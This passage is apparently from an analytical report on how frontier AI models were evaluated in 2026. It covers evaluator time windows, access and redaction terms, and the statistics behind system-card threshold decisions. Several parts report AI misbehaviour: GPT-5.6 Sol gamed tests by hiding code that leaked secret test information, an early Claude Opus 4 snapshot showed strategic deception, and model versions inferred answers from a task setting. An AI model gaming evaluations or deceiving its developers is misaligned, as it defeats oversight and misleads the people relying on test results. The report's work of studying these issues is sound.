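| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No figure given | Final model, raw reasoning, a "railfree" version | No robust measurement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning | Few tests, mostly company information |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 10 business days | API | Preliminary, five tasks |
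| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Findings dated 47 days before release | API, some company information | Early snapshot, and a later report had much more internal information |

The figures may be missing on purpose. METR (2026) puts evaluation timelines for non-public models in its most restricted class of information, which only the researchers directly involved can see.

METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Mythos 5.1 and relied heavily on information from the developer, Anthropic. It based its view primarily on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, along with background information about trends and earlier models. METR supplemented this with its own tests, including a task in which the agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language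 model as fast as possible.

Reviewing the developer's evidence is a sensible use of ten days, because METR couldn't have run 212 benchmarks itself. But it means METR mostly reviewed the developer's measurements instead of making its own, and had no time to check most of them by rerunning the tests. Evaluators also can't answer some questions by testing a model through an API. In its work on Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tried to assess whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the model was in development. The answer depends on what happened inside the company, and evaluators can learn little about that from a finished model's test scores.

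Attacks on simulated networks, like those AISI uses, take less calendar time because ten attempts can run in parallel, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took under six hours. The evaluator can still cause a delay. While AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, a developer that wanted them run on a model finished in August would have had to wait for weeks.

### The report that OpenAI had cut testing to days

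In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the story cited eight people familiar with the matter and said tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

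OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR had three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released five days after the article, so not every evaluator was limited to "days". METR still called its o3 evaluation relatively short. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests that already exist, since automation can start the runs and do a first pass over the transcripts. It answers the GPT-4 tester less well, because people have to discover an unexpected capability before anyone can automate a test for it.

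### What a short window removes, and the bias that results

An evaluator who is short of time can cut repeat runs, tasks, elicitation or transcript review, and each cut affects the result differently.

When time is short, cutting repeat runs does the least harm. Fewer runs widen the error bar but don't push the score up or down. In the time horizon example based on GPT-5's results, going from six runs per task to one added only two points to the standard error. Cutting repeats also saves less time than it appears to, because they run in parallel. Repeats protect against bias mainly by exposing broken tasks, which are easier to recognise when they fail in the same odd way six times.

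Dropping tasks reduces precision more. METR's full suite has 228 tasks, but it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and Opus 5.5 on five tasks. If the between-task variance is 0.167, as in the same example, the standard error would be 6.6 percentage points for 38 pass-or-fail tasks and 18 points for five, even with unlimited runs of each task.

Cutting elicitation makes scores too low, and in a test for harmful capabilities, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. Claude Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench was less than half its later one, an extreme example of how much a hurried test can miss.

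Unread transcripts can bias the score either way. If a run failed because of a broken environment, the score is too low. If the agent cheated, it is too high, and the second error can be enormous. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. For example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. The estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR counts these runs:

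| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. More runs wouldn't show which estimate is right, because they would presumably include more cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

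An evaluator with ten days should cut repeated runs first and protect the time for elicitation and review. But a longer window doesn't help much if the tasks are too easy. METR (2026) couldn't put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities and concluded that doing so by testing alone would require more hard tasks that were ready to run. An evaluator can write those tasks before it gets access to the model, so writing them doesn't use up the window.

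### Testing an earlier version

A developer can give evaluators more time by handing over a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from before the end of training. The evaluators then test a somewhat different model from the one customers get. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI's tests often used earlier versions. OpenAI replied that these were "basically identical" to the models it released.

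That may be true of a checkpoint from the last days of training, but not in general. For example, the newer of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints that AISI tested was probably better at network attacks than the older one.

Later training can also remove a problem that evaluators found. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic judged that further training had largely fixed the problem. Evaluators who test an early checkpoint will therefore usually underestimate the final model's capabilities, but they may also overestimate how badly it behaves.

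METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November, 47 days later. If the model improved during that time at METR's latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, its time horizon would grow by about 35%. This estimate is rough because the trend compares different models, and a single model may improve in jumps. Still, 35% is small compared with the twofold error typical of METR's horizon estimates, so testing an early snapshot probably wasn't the main source of uncertainty.

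Evaluators can rerun part of the test on the final model, but with a quick check they can reliably detect only large changes. With 50 independent runs of each version and success rates near one half, the difference must be about 28 percentage points for evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What the rules require

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories promise to give evaluation teams adequate resources. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time, rather than a binding minimum. That is twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

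The code also allows signatories to skip outside evaluation in two cases. One is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The other is when a signatory searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then take the added uncertainty into account. The first exception could matter a great deal when companies release upgrades every few months. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, and an outside test would itself help to establish whether each upgrade is "similarly safe".

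California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose what part outside evaluators played in assessing a new frontier model, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the evaluation. A developer could give an evaluator two days and still comply, provided it described the evaluator's role accurately.

### Working inside the developer

Some evaluators want to replace the short window with access that continues between releases. Companies use their models internally before anyone else can, so a test just before release comes too late for some risks. METR made this case in a January 2025 post titled "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment". Later that year, METR (2025) announced a plan for regular assessments of each company as a whole instead of one model at a time.

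In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic went further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI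 development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores that had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After eleven weeks of access, METR still had a wide range of possible answers, and the choice of analysis contributed more to that range than chance did.

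The access did let METR check Anthropic's public statements against private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with ten days of API access would have had little chance of finding this out.

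But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

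These terms are better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR needed OpenAI's approval for the whole post and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that the public can't see all safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators with deep access can see it and publish their conclusions. Brinsa objects that the public got the conclusions without the evidence. Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) had argued more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of these risks is too young for "auditing", because it has no settled methods to audit against,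 and that safety standards can't develop if they rest on private judgement.

Cotra's objection is especially strong here because METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have chosen the same one. But the alternative is often a short test that produces less evidence of any kind. Evaluators might avoid part of the conflict by asking in every agreement for the right to publish the number of tasks, the number of runs and the spread of the results, which usually reveal little about how a company trains its models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in the EconoTimes article that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

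In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for its own version with Apollo Research, METR and two other groups. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice. If all six work full time, they will spend nearly four times as much staff time as METR did on its Anthropic assessment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. For instance, METR's first assessment under its agreement covers a single training run, the largest of its kind so far.

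OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

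## What developers' safety reports conclude from a few trials

Most of the evidence about a new model comes from the developer's own tests rather than from outside evaluators. The developer describes these tests in a system card, a safety report that it publishes with the model. In the card, the developer also states whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has promised extra safeguards. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are CB-1, which concerns known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, the company has to rely on a small number of noisy results.

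### From test results to conclusions

The table covers six tests from autumn 2026. The first five come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which for the first time placed a model at the Critical level, in this case for hacking. The security company Irregular ran one of these five, CyScenarioBench. In the sixth test, people used Claude Mythos 5.2 to write research reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card on this exercise.

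| Test | Tasks | Runs per task | Result | Developer's overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in a browser component | 5 | 100%, combining the five runs | Critical for hacking |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs to reverse engineer | 4 | 99.2% solved at least once | Critical for hacking |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets to break into | Not given | 45.5% | Critical for hacking |
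| CyScenarioBench | 10 long attacks | Not given | 59% on average, 9 of 10 solved at least once | Critical for hacking |
| Research debugging | 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Not given | 78.05% | Below High for AI self-improvement |
| Biology exercise | 2 scenarios | 16 people per scenario | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Below CB-2 |

The text of OpenAI's card gives no confidence intervals for its five results. It gives 95% intervals for its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help.

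On Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. Astra clearly improved on Sol (p = 0.004, Fisher's exact test), but its success rate on targets of this kind is still uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of 27% to 65%.

SRE-Bench's 262 programs are variants of only 19 originals, so they provide less evidence than 262 unrelated programs would. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the 262 at least once. The standard error is 2.9 points if results on all the variants are independent, but 10.6 points if the model always solves either all or none of an original's variants.

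ExploitBench credits an agent for anything it achieved in any of five runs, so an agent can earn full marks without succeeding every time. An agent with a 56% chance of success on every run would earn full marks on all 41 flaws about half the time. For CyScenarioBench, the text doesn't include the number of attempts behind "at least once". An agent with a 20% chance per attempt would solve a task at least once 49% of the time in three attempts and 89% of the time in ten.

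The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives its conclusions mostly in words. Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development that it could attribute to AI, and says external testing was consistent with this. METR's five-task test of Opus 5.5 adds little support, since METR says its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

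Some reports describe tests without giving the results. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, often did this. Anthropic's 150-page report on Opus 4.5 did so several times.

### Showing an ability and ruling it out

One genuine success is enough to show an ability, but failures only limit how often the model can succeed. An agent with success rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after n failures:

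upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n. The last column of the table shows how often an agent whose success rate equals the upper bound would succeed at least once in ten further attempts.

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in ten more attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
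| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 40% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 10% |

An agent that failed all ten runs could therefore still be almost certain to succeed at least once if an attacker ran it ten more times. AISI's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones is $85 per run. At that rate, testing one model on one task would cost about $5,000 for 59 runs and $25,000 for 299.

Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target (one with all its defences in place), and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite. If those challenges were equally hard and the model tried each one once, seven failures would leave an upper bound of 35% on its success rate.

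OpenAI's own experts then reached the opposite result on other targets. They had the model attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. The experts asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model also gained elevated privileges on a hardened version of the operating system within 12 hours. A reader with only Irregular's results might have concluded that such attacks were beyond the model.

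These successes don't by themselves show that the model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, which refers to "many" hardened systems, so the company had to use judgment to generalize from two targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company first thought the model might reach the threshold, then ran more tests and decided that it had.

### Four successes in ten

Suppose a company sets a threshold at a 50% success rate, and its model succeeds in 4 of 10 runs. The Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%, so the result doesn't establish whether the model's true rate is above or below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 60% would succeed four times or fewer in about one in six ten-run tests. If the observed rate stayed at 40%, the company would need about 100 runs for the whole interval to fall below 50%.

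OpenAI's research debugging test may be a real case of this. The score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs, which gives an interval of 63% to 88%. OpenAI concludes that the model is below its indicative threshold for High, but the text doesn't give the threshold. The conclusion would hold if the threshold is 95%, but if it is 80%, solving one more bug would have put the model above it.

METR's benchmark-based estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic has the same problem. Its interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz cites METR's report in objecting to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research, but the estimate alone can't settle the dispute because the interval includes 2. Benchmark scores can also rise faster for reasons other than AI's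 help with research, so the estimate doesn't measure the same quantity as the one in the card.

### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

More runs would narrow these intervals, but a precise score can still be misleading. In a biology test that OpenAI has retired, the agent received five candidate proteins and had to find the one that binds to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%. If each of the 492 binding sites in the data supplied one independent task, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 0.6%, far below OpenAI's threshold of 30%.

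Yet picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI hadn't told the agent that only one answer was correct, so the agent may have lost credit by naming several or none. Whatever the cause, the score can't be a good measure of what the model knows about proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a setting whose name included "single_true".

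Refusals can distort a score too. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. This adjustment is sensible in a safety test because it gives an upper limit on the model's knowledge. But the 27-point difference comes from the model's safety training, and repeating the questions wouldn't show which of the refused ones the model could have answered.

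A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to take control of the program. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the results, so it built another version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

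Even a sound test may not represent the danger it is meant to measure. OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical level in biology use stand-ins for dangerous work, such as predicting which animals' cells a bat coronavirus can enter, or how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. In another of the tests, the model predicts how well variants of a harmless virus shell will assemble. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. With 1,100 variants in the test, the sampling error is only about 0.02, so the model is probably below the threshold. This is good evidence about the model's ability to predict virus shell assembly, but much weaker evidence about whether it could help an expert design a new pathogen.

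### Scoring the best of several runs

Developers can reply that they score models generously, as with ExploitBench's five combined runs. That method suits hacking because an attacker needs only one attack that works, and an average can hide a single success. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on evading the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. Versions of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without safety training scored 0.728 and 0.726, a negligible difference. But one of GPT-6 Astra's responses was the first SecureBio had seen get full credit on both criteria. Expert reviewers questioned its efficiency and reliability, so it may not work in practice, but it deserves more attention than the change in the average.

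Taking the best of five runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a model that fails all five, and the upper bound on its success rate remains 45%. The number of runs also changes what a threshold means. A model that succeeds 13% of the time on a single run has a 50% chance of at least one success in five runs. With ten runs, it needs a single-run success rate of only 7% to have the same chance. The test can't determine how many attempts a realistic attacker would get, so someone has to decide that separately.

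In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". This avoids one common way of underrating a model, but the result is an upper bound only for the methods OpenAI tried. A better scaffold or a larger token budget could still raise the score.

### Setting the threshold below the danger

A company can also allow for error by adding safeguards before a model's measured success rate reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate, and the company adds safeguards if at least two of ten runs succeed. It would then miss a model with a true rate of 50% only 1% of the time. Ten runs are enough for this rule, although they were far too few to tell 40% from 50%. The rule would cause some false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 10% would trigger the safeguards 26% of the time.

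The margin has to allow for weak elicitation as well as chance. If an attacker could get a 50% success rate from a model that scores only 10% in the company's test, the model would go undetected 74% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability in biology on three of four tests. For instance, it scored 56% on 322 questions about virology experiments, far above the threshold of 31%, which OpenAI based on the scores of 36 experts. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, but acknowledges that laboratory studies might later show otherwise. It may retire two of the three tests that the model passed because they have become too easy, but that hardly weakens the decision to keep the safeguards.

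The Critical threshold for biology depends much more on opinion. OpenAI chose thresholds for the three newest tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult. One of these tests involves predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein. The standard model scored 0.40 and a version without safety training scored 0.35. OpenAI used the higher score, and both are well below the threshold of 0.60. The measurement may be good enough to show that the model is below 0.60, but the claim that models scoring below 0.60 aren't dangerous is the experts' judgment.

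Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) introduced new versions of the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A revision can make a threshold clearer or more relevant, but a safety margin is convincing only if the company sets it before seeing the results it applies to.

### Weighing many kinds of evidence

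Developers rarely base a decision on one test. This is their best defence against error, because different tests have different faults. The decision about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability drew on public benchmarks, a benchmark with new flaws, Irregular's tests and attacks that OpenAI's experts supervised. All of them showed a large improvement, and it is hard to think of one mistake that could explain all these results.

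Agreement between tests is less reassuring when they share a weakness. Suppose each of four tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, all four will miss it 0.16% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that poor elicitation ruins all four at once, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time, and adding more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that.

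Anthropic's biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 shows how much judgment it can take to draw conclusions from a few trials. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed, as did 14 of 16 in the scenario about rare earths. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

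The Wilson interval for 13 of 16 is 57% to 93%, but it isn't very meaningful here because participants worked in teams, so their answers weren't independent, and they were guessing how they would have done without the model. A comparison group working without the model would have measured the difference directly.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz describes such decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes", although most of them turn out well. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an earlier post, was harsher. It supported the safety level Anthropic had chosen for that model but said the process "is breaking down". If a company weighs a dozen results without stating in advance how they count, two careful people can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and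 more runs won't show which of them is right.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

Mowshowitz is more worried that each new model will look only a little better than the last, until one is far more dangerous. In the November post, he predicts that someone will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses, and adds, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

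A few runs are enough to reveal a large jump on a task the developer already tests, so small samples aren't the main reason for this doubt. OpenAI's tests caught a large improvement in hacking before GPT-6 Astra's release.

Biology is harder to test because developers can't ask a model to make a weapon and see whether it works. Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on substitute tests, which might not reveal a jump in the dangerous ability. Anthropic's case that its model does not reach CB-2 also rests partly on weaknesses such as poor judgment about novelty. After release, a skilled user might make up for these with a better scaffold or by dividing the work differently between people and the model. More runs before release can't test methods that nobody has invented yet, so developers would have to repeat the tests on released models as methods improve.

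Anthropic lists a related limitation in the part of its August report on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It warns that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale."

### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, a voluntary 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is the most specific about results. Developers who follow it explain how they ran and scored each test, and report the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. A NIST publication by Keller and colleagues distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of tasks from accuracy on other tasks of the same kind. An uncertainty interval is hard to interpret unless the developer says which of the two it describes. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice commit to rigorous evaluations that others could reproduce, but the code sets no minimum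 number of runs. They send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so readers can't tell from a public system card whether they comply.

OpenAI's card partly meets the STREAM reporting standard. It describes the biology tests' questions, scoring, human experts and thresholds in enough detail for a reader to follow the reasoning. Its text gives much less detail about repeated runs and uncertainty. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on a test of 108 questions about laboratory procedures. One pass with each answer marked right or wrong couldn't produce that score, since 44 correct answers would be 40.74% and 45 would be 41.67%. OpenAI must have averaged several passes or given partial credit, but it doesn't specify which in the text.

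The human baselines need intervals too. OpenAI set the threshold for another laboratory test at the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so it depends on the scores of two or three people. GPT-6 Astra's raw score of 48% was well above the 36.4% threshold, but a closer result would have been hard to interpret.

STREAM doesn't cover hacking or AI research, but its questions about runs and uncertainty apply equally well to the first five tests in the table at the start of this section. The text gives the number of tasks for all five, the number of runs for two and an interval for none. Readers can calculate a rough interval for Sandbox Bench because the card gives the number of successes, but to do so for CyScenarioBench's average of 59%, they would need to know how results varied between the ten tasks.

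OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) improves the presentation by listing the tests used to assess a threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results were meant to count. Small tests are more acceptable when the developer labels them as informational. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the description of Bio-Probe, which asks the model to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and it uses only 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If OpenAI scored each prediction as right or wrong, 15 correct out of 21 would have an interval of 50% to 86%, which barely excludes guessing.
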